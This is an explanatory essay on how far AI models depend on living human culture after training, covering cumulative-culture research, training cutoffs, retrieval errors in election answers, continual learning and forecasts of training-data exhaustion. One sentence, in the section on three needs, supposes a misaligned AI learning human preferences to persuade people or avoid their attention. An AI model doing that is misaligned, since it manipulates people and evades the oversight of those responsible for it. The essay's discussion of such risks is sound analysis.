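# Do AI systems stay dependent on human culture after training?

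## What is the difference between inheriting a culture and taking part in one?

Cumulative culture is the knowledge and skill, from boatbuilding and medicine to mathematics and law, that each generation inherits, uses, corrects and adds to, until it exceeds what one person could invent. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their knowledge from a written record of this culture that stops at a fixed date for each model. After that date, people continue to report events, run experiments, find mistakes in their beliefs and change their minds about what they want. How much AI systems still need the results is partly a question about software and partly an older question about culture, which anthropologists have studied by looking at small societies that gained or lost skills.

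### How culture accumulates

In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue that people were able to spread across the globe less because of individual intelligence than because they learned from one another. Their main example is the Central Inuit of Arctic Canada, where winter months averaged between −25 and −35 °C. The Inuit made parkas from the skins of caribou they killed in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. They sewed waterproof boots with needles that left holes narrower than the thread, and burned seal fat in soapstone lamps. They also lashed a web of sinew to the backs of their short bows because their driftwood was weak under tension. Boyd and colleagues doubt that anyone could work all this out alone.

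Two Arctic expeditions offer a rough test of whether inherited knowledge can replace learning from living people. Sir John Franklin's British expedition became trapped in the ice at King William Island in 1846, in the middle of Netsilik Inuit territory. The ships had set out with three years of food and an extensive library. The crews had two years to learn to live off the land, and every man died. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island in 1903 and 1904. He learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew survived. Franklin's library did not give his crews the help that Amundsen got from the Netsilik, though the comparison is loose because Amundsen's crew was far smaller and so easier to feed.

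Such skills develop because a group keeps an improvement and the next person starts from it. Researchers call this mechanism the ratchet, after the toothed wheel that turns only one way. *The origins of human cumulative culture* (Migliano and Vinicius, 2022) lists it alongside faithful copying, teaching, innovation and the recombination of old ideas. The improvements are usually small. *The cultural evolution of technology* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich) describes how blacksmiths in eighteenth-century North America gave the European axe a heavier, flatter back end, which balanced the swing and doubled as a hammer. That change took about a century, and the modern ship's rudder took more than five centuries. Small steps work because a slight random change to a decent bow has roughly an even chance of improving it, while a large one almost always makes it worse. Most of the advantage therefore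 comes from starting with a good design that someone else has already reached.

People can also keep a practice going without knowing why it works, in which case they can't write the reason down. In Fiji, taboos against eating certain fish protect pregnant and nursing women from toxins, but the women give quite different reasons for the taboos and pass on little besides the rule itself. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* (Richerson and Boyd, 2020) repeats a similar example about bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long soaking and toasting make it edible, but harmful amounts of cyanide can be too small to taste, so a cook who trusted experience alone might well skip a step.

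### What a record leaves out

The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland, now known as the Inughuit, lost several of their ancestors' skills. Two explorers who wintered with them in 1853 and 1861 found no kayaks, no bows and no leisters, the three-pronged spears that other Inuit used for fishing, although the local streams were full of char. According to Boyd and colleagues, the Polar Inuit remembered that these tools had existed but could not make them.

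People who still practised the skills brought them back. In the 1860s, about sixteen Inuit arrived from Baffin Island. One of them, still alive in 1903, told the explorer Knud Rasmussen that the newcomers had taught their hosts to build kayaks, shoot with bows, spear salmon and give snow houses a long entrance tunnel. *Introducing the North Water* (Hastrup, Mosbech and Grønnow, 2018) reproduces this testimony. The newcomers adopted the local sledge, which they judged better than their own. The new kayaks at first had the broad Baffin Island shape, but over the next half-century builders brought the design back towards the slimmer boats of West Greenland. This redesign is the clearest case here of taking part in a culture, because people used what they had received, found faults in it and changed it.

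Why the skills disappeared is less certain. Boyd and colleagues blame an epidemic in the 1820s that killed the older, knowledgeable people, because custom required the survivors to bury the dead people's possessions too. But according to Hastrup and colleagues, the kayaks, bows and leisters were already gone when Europeans first met the group in the late 1810s, so the epidemic cannot have started the loss. *Life around the North Water ecosystem* (Hastrup, Andersen and colleagues, 2018) places the loss well before the nineteenth century, after a period of isolation and falling numbers, and mentions that the abandoned crafts needed wood. A shortage of wood may have stopped the work before anyone forgot how to do it. On any of these accounts, the group went at least forty years without practising these crafts, and memory alone did not bring the tools back.

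A fuller record would have helped, but it would have been enormous. Boyd and colleagues estimate that an Inuit manual of technology would run to hundreds of pages, and that a competent adult would need volumes of similar length on natural history, social rules, language and stories. Even a good manual assumes that the reader has some practical experience. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (2025) argues that trial and error works best as part of apprenticeship or other guided practice. A record also keeps its mistakes. When a community discovers that a remedy does harm, it can change what it teaches, but a copy of last year's handbook still recommends the remedy.

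### Henrich's model of gain and loss

Copying degrades a difficult skill, since most pupils end up worse than their teacher. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, worked out when a group can make up for this. His model has N learners, all of whom try to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most fall short and a few, through luck or experiment, do better. The symbol α stands for how far the most common result falls below the expert's skill, and β for how widely the learners' guesses spread. In each generation the average skill then changes by

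−α + β(ε + ln N)

where ln is the natural logarithm and ε is Euler's constant, about 0.577.

Henrich derives the formula through the Price equation, a general accounting rule for selection, but the reasoning has two steps. He draws the learners' results from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. The best of N people on such a curve is on average β ln N above the mean, so a larger group has a better expert to copy. The next set of learners averages α − εβ below that expert. The εβ appears because the long tail raises the mean above the most common result. Subtracting this loss from the β ln N gain gives the formula.

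Skill holds steady when the number of learners, N, equals e^(α/β − ε). If α is four times β, about 31 learners are enough. If it is seven times β, the group needs about 616. Each increase of one in this ratio multiplies the number needed by about 2.7, so a ratio of eight requires nearly 1,700 learners. A skill of that difficulty would improve among 4,000 learners and decay among 1,000. A larger spread, β, helps the group because learners who make different mistakes are more likely to find an improvement.

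Henrich built the model to explain the loss of skills in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians used about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and barbed fishing spears. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools in layers 7,000 years old, and one for every fifteen in layers 4,000 years old. Bone tools disappear soon afterwards. Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact and leaves out children, the old, and the sex that did not practise a given craft, which gives an effective N of about 800. By his formula, a group of that size can maintain skills with a ratio of α to β of up to about 7.3. It would slowly lose harder skills while easier ones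 kept improving. Tasmanian stone tools did become somewhat finer.

### The dispute over population size

Other researchers reject both the example and the general claim. Read (2006) argued in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* that the Tasmanians' tools were adequate for their tasks, and that a change in their technology or in how they got food explains the lost skills better than a shortage of experts does. Read also wanted to separate motor skill from knowledge. Henrich replied in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models* (2006) that "skill" in the model covers both. This fits his original examples, which range from throwing spears to knowing medicinal plants.

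The most thorough critique came ten years later. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) point out that bone points are the only type of artifact the Tasmanians are known to have given up. To make one, a person only had to break a long bone and rub the end on something rough. The Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are all harder to make. If Vaesen and colleagues are right, Tasmania differed from the mainland but lost very few difficult skills. They also object that children in small societies learn mostly from their parents, whereas in the model everyone copies the best person available, and that a group with few experts can make up for it by practising more.

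In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied to the point about parents with a result from the 2004 paper. If learners copy the expert only some of the time and their parents otherwise, gains and losses both slow down, but the break-even number stays the same. The effect disappears only if learners copy nobody but their parents, and they cite evidence that people in small societies learn first from their parents and later from anyone visibly better. They did not respond to the point about Tasmania, leaving it for a separate paper.

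Comparisons across many societies have not settled whether larger populations have more complex toolkits. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size against at least one rival explanation, and only two found this effect, both among peoples who produce food. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, likewise report it in 40 farming and herding groups. *Expanding the causal menu* (2024) reports that among hunter-gatherers, the risk of food shortages predicts toolkits better than population density does. Henrich and colleagues respond that a census is the wrong measure because N in the theory, as the 2004 paper proposed, is the number of people who exchange information, which often includes neighbouring groups. This definition makes the theory hard to refute, since few studies have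 measured such exchange. In laboratory experiments, larger groups learning new tasks do tend to keep more skill, which supports the mechanism but doesn't show that it drove events in prehistory. Read and Andersson, in *Cultural Complexity and Complexity Evolution*, doubt even the mechanism because they argue it requires implausibly high levels of skill.

Larger societies divide up their work, and a full-time smith gets more practice than a part-time one, so a link between population size and tools need not come from a larger choice of experts. *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* (2023) presents a model in which this division of labour enriches a culture but also makes it easier to lose. On that model, the Norse settlement in Greenland, with several thousand people at most, may have been too small to sustain its specialists once contact with other Norse populations lapsed.

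Henrich's formula is therefore a poor guide to how many people a culture needs. It is better supported as an account of how skill can grow, which requires that learners vary and can tell who did better.

### How a language model inherits

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It consists mainly of weights, often many billions of numbers, that determine how likely each possible next token is after a given sequence. The weights start out random. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a program goes through a huge collection of web pages, books and computer code, compares the model's prediction with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. After trillions of these comparisons, the weights encode grammar, facts, styles of argument and a good deal of practical skill, none of which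 anyone entered by hand.

After pretraining, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers change that in post-training, using examples, ratings and rewards to shape its behaviour and add abilities. Much of this material is human feedback. People write example answers, correct bad ones, choose the better of two replies or write grading rules. Developers also use reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The model attempts a task many times, and training makes the behaviour behind successful attempts more likely. This requires a verifier, meaning anything that can be used to distinguish good output from bad, such as a person, a program that tests code, a proof checker or a laboratory measurement.

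Developers usually fix a model's weights before release. After that, new information reaches the model through its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at one time. The window may hold a user's question, the conversation so far and documents from a search (a technique called retrieval). A model can use this morning's news if someone puts it in the window, but this doesn't change the weights, which reflect only training text from before a date called the training cutoff.

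Set beside the Polar Inuit, such a system is safer in one respect. Its weights do not fade for want of practice, and copying them introduces no errors. Henrich notes that perfect copying means α and β are both zero, in which case his formula gives zero for any N. A million identical copies of a model would lose nothing by copying one another, and would gain nothing either. To improve, they need variation and a way to pick out what is better. Variation is cheap, because a model can produce many different answers to the same question. The verifier is the harder part. For some tasks a machine can do the checking, for others only people can at present, and the balance between the two decides much of what AI still takes from living culture. (Models that pass discoveries to one another face the same requirement.)

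The inheritance is also uneven, because pretraining covers only what people recorded. This favours law, programming and published science over knowledge such as how a tool should feel in the hand. A model may describe kayak building at length, but the description will only be as good as what builders happened to record.

### Three needs, and whose they are

The claim that AI depends on people combines three needs that a system can have separately: keeping up with what has happened and changed, becoming able to do new tasks (including discovering things nobody yet knows), and learning what people want. For example, a theorem-proving system could improve for years without any news, and a travel assistant may need this week's timetable but no new skills. Sensors and automatic checks could in principle meet much of the first two needs, but the third requires evidence about people themselves.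 The existing record reveals a lot about human preferences, but when someone's preferences change, the evidence has to come from that person's words or behaviour.

An AI company's needs may differ from an AI system's own needs. The company needs a product that customers will pay for, so it buys ratings of tone and helpfulness, licenses news and hires specialists to write test questions. Its spending is evidence of what sells and which methods are cheapest this year. An AI system with its own goals might have no use for much of that, but it would still need accurate knowledge of the world, and perhaps new skills, where its goals required them. A company's decision to keep buying human data or to stop would therefore not prove whether such a system could manage without people.

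Informational dependence, the need for knowledge or judgement that only living people supply, is also separate from the need for their labour. A data centre needs electricians, spare parts and a power supply however much its models know. The distinction matters most for a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users would reject. Such a system could depend on human technicians while needing nothing further from human culture, or the reverse. It would also have reason to learn what people want, even with no wish to provide it, because that knowledge helps it persuade people or avoid their attention.

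## What happens to a model's knowledge when training stops?

A language model is out of date on the day of its release. Its developer stops adding new text some months earlier, then needs time for the remaining training and for safety tests. OpenAI's technical documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's training cutoff as 30 April 2026. OpenAI published the safety report for its release, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), four months later, on 3 September. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a shorter gap, from June 2026 to 1 September. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had a much longer gap, from a cutoff of January 2025 to its release in February 2026.

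A newer model does not always have newer knowledge. Anthropic again lists a cutoff of June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2, which followed in November. Customers also keep using a model long after its release. The training text of an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, ends in January 2026. Anthropic will not retire that model before June 2027, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5*, and by then its most recent training text will be about sixteen months old.

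### One date for many subjects

A model's stated cutoff is the latest date its training text could come from, but its knowledge may be much weaker for the months just before that date. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date that a model's knowledge of a given source reflects. They estimated it without access to the training data, by testing models on versions of the same material from different dates to find which version best matched each model's knowledge. The effective cutoffs often differed greatly from the stated ones, and they varied between sources within a single model.

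Part of the reason is that people go on writing about events long after they happen. A copy of the web made in June consists mostly of pages from earlier years, and it contains less text about the last few months than will eventually exist. Anthropic now publishes two dates for each model, one for the training data and one for "reliable knowledge", although for Fable 5.1 both are June 2026.

Outsiders can also estimate a model's cutoff by asking it about dated events. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tested xAI's Grok-4 this way. The model's accuracy stayed high for events from 2021 until late 2024, then dropped, and refusals rose sharply. Refusals alone would be weak evidence of a cutoff, because a developer can train a model to decline questions about later events. Because accuracy fell at the same time, the training text probably ended around then.

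### Why the weights stay fixed

Developers could keep training a model after its release, but *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes problems with both obvious methods. Repeating pretraining on a larger dataset is effective but costs too much to do often. Training the existing weights on new text alone is cheaper, but repeated updates tend to damage what the model already knows.

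A fixed model is also easier to check. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), a report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that a system able to learn while in use could gain dangerous abilities after its developer had tested it.

Behrouz and colleagues compare a model whose training has stopped to a person with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but cannot form new ones. If a user explains a new tax rule to a chatbot, the chatbot can apply it for the rest of the conversation, but that knowledge is gone before the next conversation begins, as MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* explains.

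### Looking things up

Retrieval gives a model information from after its training cutoff, one question at a time. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the last day to register to vote in Michigan. The model, or the software around it, writes a search query. A search engine returns a list of pages, and a program extracts their text and puts the most relevant passages into the context window with the question. These passages make some answers far more likely than others, so a date from an official website can outweigh an older date that was common in the training text. The search doesn't change the model's weights, so the next person who asks the same question triggers a new search.

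GPT-6 Astra's context window holds about a million tokens, the equivalent of several long books, so space is rarely the problem. But a web search may miss the right page, the page may be out of date, or the model may misread it. In most cases, a person also has to have written the page and left it open to AI companies' crawlers, which a growing number of websites now block.

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a study of such failures in seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. The study covered 151,872 answers to common voter questions across 63 contested races, according to Gardner's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026). In the October results, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate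 Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of the answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the errors could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

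Anthropic disputed the test conditions, saying that part of the test ran through its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, NPR). The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results from the ordinary website. If so, the interface explains little of Claude's error rate. The study also found that accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Election offices publish their deadlines, so the large differences between products probably come from how each one searches for information and uses it.

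Even a careful search can return a page with false information. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, published in The Washington Post, Schaul and Duncan (2026) tested six chatbots on addresses in every US county and analysed more than 3,000 of the resulting guides. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist. Many errors came from websites whose false information appeared to be AI-generated. OpenAI and Anthropic had both arranged to receive trusted election information, but this did not prevent significant errors.

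### Forecasting with fresh news

Retrieval looks much better in forecasting, where a model has to weigh recent reports instead of finding a single fact. Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI bots and professional forecasters estimate the probability of future events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots that season by an average of 0.26 points per question. The p-value was 0.935, meaning two equally good teams would differ by at least this much about 94% of the time. The bots had trailed by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

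However, the best bots are not typical. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, and four of the ten professionals each beat every bot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports similar results for the leading systems on a second benchmark, comparing them with people who have exceptional forecasting records.

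The choice of search service seems to matter little. In the spring season, Metaculus ran eleven bots that used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search setups, and any differences between their scores could have been due to chance.

A model with months-old weights can therefore use fresh information about as well as skilled people do. It does worse on voting rules, possibly because the correct deadline for one district may appear on a single official page among many outdated ones. Many outlets cover a major event, so one bad article does little harm to a forecast. But both the bots and the professionals needed people to report the news.

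### Putting new knowledge into the weights

Continual learning means making lasting changes to what a model knows or can do after its release, without full retraining. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new task makes a model worse at old ones (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025, *Introducing Nested Learning*). It happens because a model uses the same weights for many subjects. The weights that change to make this month's news more probable may also contribute to French grammar, tax law and chess, so the update can disturb all three. Pretraining keeps correcting such damage because it mixes subjects, but an update on new text alone does not.

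*Language Models Need Sleep*, by researchers at Google and Cornell University, is one of the more detailed attempts at a solution. An early version appeared in September 2025, and Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented the work to a wider audience in October 2026. The method divides a model's memory into blocks that update at different rates, for example one every 1,000 steps and the next every 10,000. Before a fast block updates, the model stops taking in new material and goes through two stages, which the researchers compare to deep sleep and dreaming.

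The first stage copies recent knowledge into a slower block:

1. The software calculates the fast block's next update but does not apply it yet.
2. It adds a small set of new weights to the slower block and freezes all the others, so that the new knowledge cannot overwrite the old.
3. The model as it was before the update acts as a teacher. The expanded model, with the update in place, acts as a student, and training adjusts only the new weights until the student's output resembles the teacher's.
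4. The software applies the update and clears the temporary weights in the fast block, which frees them for later use.

In step 3, the student also has to finish passages that the teacher has written. It earns the reward

r = γ r_sem + (1 − γ) r_abs

where r_sem is 1 if the student's version has the same meaning as the teacher's and 0 if not. The second term, r_abs, measures how closely the wording matches, and γ sets the balance between the two.

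In the dreaming stage, the model writes synthetic data about what it has recently learned. The software trains a separate copy of the model on each selected piece and rewards the model for pieces that improve a copy's test performance. This stage builds on SEAL, an earlier MIT method in which a model generates its own training data from new material.

Behrouz and colleagues gave a model passages of text and later asked it questions about them without showing it the passages again. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after the model studied one passage at a time and after it studied 200 together.

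| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No study | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Ordinary further training | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |
| Full sleep method | 48.9 | 46.2 |

Ordinary training on the passages barely improved accuracy. Most of the gain came from dreaming, and the full method beat SEAL by only two or three points. The model still got more than half the questions wrong, although the answers were in the passages. Retrieval would have given the model those passages when it answered.

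The first stage did more to prevent forgetting. The researchers had models learn Manchu and Kalamang, two languages absent from their pretraining, one after the other. A model that relied only on its context window lost most of its ability to translate them. A version with three rounds of consolidation did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately.

These results come from small models with up to eight billion weights, and 200 passages are very few compared with a year of news. The method also still depends on human sources. The passages came from Wikipedia and people wrote the test questions, so the model was storing knowledge that people had already written down.

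### Learning from its own experience

A model can also learn something nobody has told it and keep it in notes instead of weights. Epoch AI tests this with EBR-bench, in which models repeatedly play *Earthborne Rangers*, a fairly obscure card-based board game. The tested part of the game has 21 possible objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours. The models get the rules and can write notes between attempts.

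In July 2026, Epoch AI found little evidence that models learned from playing a game repeatedly. Over up to 30 playthroughs, the scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed roughly flat and far below an expert's score of 20. The models tried few of the available decks of cards and kept making the same tactical mistakes. With a strategy guide from an experienced player, they completed only two to three and a half more objectives.

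That finding held for only a few months. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, frontier models since the release of GPT-6 Astra in September have averaged above the median human and occasionally matched the best human, though only 13 people completed the human comparison. Astra's first scores relied on one powerful card that let it bypass much of the game's difficulty, which the best human player also used. Epoch AI then banned the card, and Astra's published score comes from games without it.

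A high score could still reflect general ability and not practice. To separate the two, Epoch AI compares a model's best result after ten playthroughs with its best result when it gets only two. In July the difference was about zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was gaining five objectives from the extra practice in one version of the test, and other leading models were gaining two or three. The internet has little useful advice on this version of the game, so apart from the rules, these gains came from the models' own play. (Developers can also train such experience into the weights before release, through reinforcement learning.)

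How much a model learns this way depends partly on the software around it. An outside audit of EBR-bench in July found that models filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them, and Epoch AI accepts that models might learn more with a different design. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes a process for organising an agent's memories and correcting mistakes in them, which the company also calls dreaming. The software can make a large difference. On ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts models in unfamiliar environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 99.9% when the software also preserved the model's earlier reasoning.

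### Which knowledge goes stale

Much of what a model misses after its training cutoff is true only because people made it so. Legislatures change laws, companies change prices and voters replace officials. A model cannot deduce from older records a registration deadline that a state set last month. It has to get the date from someone's announcement, an official database or observations of what people do. Automatic feeds can deliver some of this information, such as share prices, without anyone writing an article, but those prices still result from decisions made by people and the programs that trade for them.

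Nature mostly changes more slowly than culture. Iron's melting point stays the same, so what a model learned about it remains correct after training stops. Weather and epidemics change quickly, but instruments and laboratory tests can track much of both. Human knowledge of nature also changes faster than nature does, so a model may lack a discovery or correction from the month after its cutoff. It can look this up if someone has published it, but a system with the right instruments could in principle find the evidence in the physical world without reading anything new by people.

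## How much human writing is left to train on?

Search results and small updates to the weights can keep a model up to date on recent events, but pretraining needs text in bulk. For years, developers improved their models partly by training them on more text. Nature reported in December 2024 that the amount of text used to train a language model had risen about a hundredfold since 2020, to tens of trillions of tokens. The supply of human writing grows far more slowly, so if the trend continued, developers would eventually be using all the suitable text online.

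### Counting the words on the web

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known forecast of when AI developers would run out of human text to train on. It compares the stock of human text, meaning everything people have recorded so far, with the amount that developers use. The team at Epoch AI rewrote the paper in 2024, and the new version starts with the indexed web, the pages that search engines list.

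Google does not publish the size of its index, so the researchers estimated it from how common individual words are. If a word appears on one in every thousand pages in a large sample of the web, and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. The researchers repeated this for 100 words and got a median estimate of 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1,200 billion.

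The average web page contains about 7,000 bytes of plain text, based on Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers train on. A token is about four bytes. Combined with the estimated number of pages, these central values give roughly 440 trillion tokens. The researchers' median is higher, at 510 trillion, because they carried the uncertainty in each number through the calculation. Their 95% interval runs from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

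Much of this text is of little use for training. From filtering experiments, the researchers concluded that developers can use 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without making a model much worse. They then raised their estimate three to five times, because a model learns more from a text by going through it several times. A fifth of 510 trillion tokens is about 100 trillion, which repetition raises to 300 to 500 trillion. In a summary under the same title, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) put the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Perhaps a third of that is distinct text, and the rest comes from counting repeated passes over it.

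The 2022 version found only about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and predicted that developers would use it all by 2024. The estimate rose about thirtyfold in two years because researchers learned that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than curated collections of books and papers, and that models could usefully train on the same text more than once. The size of the stock therefore depends heavily on what developers know how to use.

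### From text to dates

A model's weights are also called parameters. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that a developer with a fixed amount of computing power, or compute, gets the best model by training on about 20 tokens per parameter. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter and token. With N parameters, D tokens and C operations:

D = 20N

C = 6ND

If D is 300 trillion tokens, N is 15 trillion parameters and the training compute, C, is 6 × (1.5 × 10^13) × (3 × 10^14), or 2.7 × 10^28 operations. Villalobos and colleagues give about 5 × 10^28, which corresponds to the 400 trillion tokens they project for 2028.

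By Epoch AI's count, the largest known training run is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. The run in the example is 54 times larger. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate a 54-fold increase takes two and a half years. Counting from Grok 4's release in July 2025, developers would reach the limit around the start of 2028. That agrees with the forecast's median of 2028 and falls within its 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. However, companies keep the figures for their largest models secret, so the true record is probably higher. Part of a modern run goes to reinforcement learning, which needs much less new text.

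These dates assume that developers want the best model for a given amount of training compute. They often prefer a smaller model trained on more text, because it costs less to run. Researchers call this overtraining. With the same compute, training on five times as many tokens per parameter takes about 2.2 (√5) times as much text. Villalobos and colleagues projected that developers would use the full stock in 2027 with fivefold overtraining, and in 2025 with hundredfold overtraining.

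### What developers have used since 2024

Elon Musk has claimed that AI companies have exhausted all human data for training, and OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever has spoken of "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* disputes this, and no published training set comes near 300 trillion tokens. The leading US companies rarely disclose theirs, but several other developers do. For example, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) and DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), both from Chinese companies, report the amount of text and the size of the model. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, does the same for a family of six models.

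Most of these models use only some of their parameters for any one token. The table counts only those "active" parameters, since they determine how much compute training takes.

| Model | Tokens in pretraining (trillions) | Active parameters (billions) | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 15.5 | 32 | about 480 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 | 49 | about 670 |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 15.1 | 23.6 | about 640 |
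| K2-Horizon 7B | 22 | 6.9 | about 3,200 |

The training set sizes that companies publish have grown more slowly than Epoch AI expected. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and DeepSeek used 33 trillion two years later, which is growth of about 1.5 times a year. Villalobos and colleagues had measured growth of 2.4 times a year, which would have led to about 86 trillion tokens by 2026. Two South Korean models from August 2026 were trained on fewer tokens than Llama 3. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion, and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports 8.2 trillion. The richest companies may have kept growing their training sets at the earlier rate without disclosing it, but they also had reasons to slow down. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes the disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and reports of diminishing returns from larger pretraining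 runs.

Token totals are also a less reliable measure of how much human writing models train on than they once were. About 10 trillion tokens of K2-Horizon's pretraining data are synthetic (written or altered by models), and A.X K2's total includes text from stronger models.

The last column of the table suggests that the stock could run out sooner. All four models were trained on far more than the recommended 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio applies to models that use every parameter for every token, and the best ratio for other models is probably higher. But K2-Horizon 7B does use all its parameters, and it was trained on about 160 times the recommended amount. If a developer trained a much larger model at DeepSeek's ratio, 300 trillion tokens would suit about 450 billion active parameters and take 8 × 10^26 operations, less than twice the compute of Grok 4. Developers usually overtrain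 their largest models less than their small ones, because each extra token takes more compute in a larger model. Still, whether the stock runs out this year or in the 2030s depends as much on the number of tokens per parameter as on the amount of compute.

Epoch AI does not appear to have revised its estimate since 2024. The newest items in its *Our latest work*, up to 3 December 2026, are about chips, spending and model performance. The published evidence does not rule out any of Epoch AI's dates from 2026 onwards, but it does not support the scenario in which developers had used all the available human writing by 2025.

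### Reading the same text again

Training on the same text up to four times is nearly as good as training on the same total amount of new text, but the benefit of further repetition falls quickly. Muennighoff and colleagues showed this in 2023, and *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) still treats it as the standard result. A survey, *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), puts the penalty for four passes at about 0.5% of the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. With four passes, a developer needs only about 5 different tokens per parameter, or 75 trillion for the 15-trillion-parameter model in the example. But Epoch AI's 300 trillion already accounts for repetition, so the limit can't be raised by the same factor again.

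More recent studies consider developers who have plenty of compute but limited text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) defines the total number of training tokens as D = U × E, where U is the number of unique tokens and E is the number of passes over them. If U is fixed, a developer can use extra compute for more passes, a larger model, or stronger regularisation (techniques that discourage a model from memorising its training text).

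Extra passes over the same text and extra parameters help only up to a point. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model of 300 million parameters was trained repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens. Its predictions of new text improved, then got worse because it had begun to fit details specific to the training text. Making the model larger also eventually worsened its predictions. In the formula that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted, further passes eventually stop helping but never do harm. They had excluded most of the runs that got worse.

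Repetition may also help large models less than small ones. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) examines several ways of getting more tokens out of a fixed collection, including repetition and paraphrase, and finds that the extra tokens lose value as scale increases. If this continues up to the largest models, a multiplier of three to five is too high for them, and they are the models that would need it.

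Developers can choose which texts to repeat. The appendix to *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists the number of passes for each source, with zero for excluded sources. Developers can also enlarge the model without adding text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that, with 300 trillion tokens, this could bring gains equivalent to a further hundredfold increase in compute before progress levelled off. If compute grew fivefold a year, that increase would take about three years.

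### Video, private messages and old books

Images and video would add less training data than their file sizes suggest. Villalobos and colleagues count one image, or one second of video, as about 30 tokens of text. At that rate, the world's images come to about 300 trillion tokens and its video to about 1,350 trillion, before any filtering. They conclude that this would not change the forecast much. But the 30-token figure is little more than a guess. It is a midpoint between one estimate of three tokens per image and the hundreds that image-processing models often use, so the true value of video could be several times higher or lower.

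Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought more highly of visual data. According to Nature, he calculated that a four-year-old has taken in 50 times as much data through the eyes as a language model gets from 10 trillion tokens. Much of that visual data is repetitive, since a room looks almost the same from one second to the next, but it includes details of the physical world that people seldom write down.

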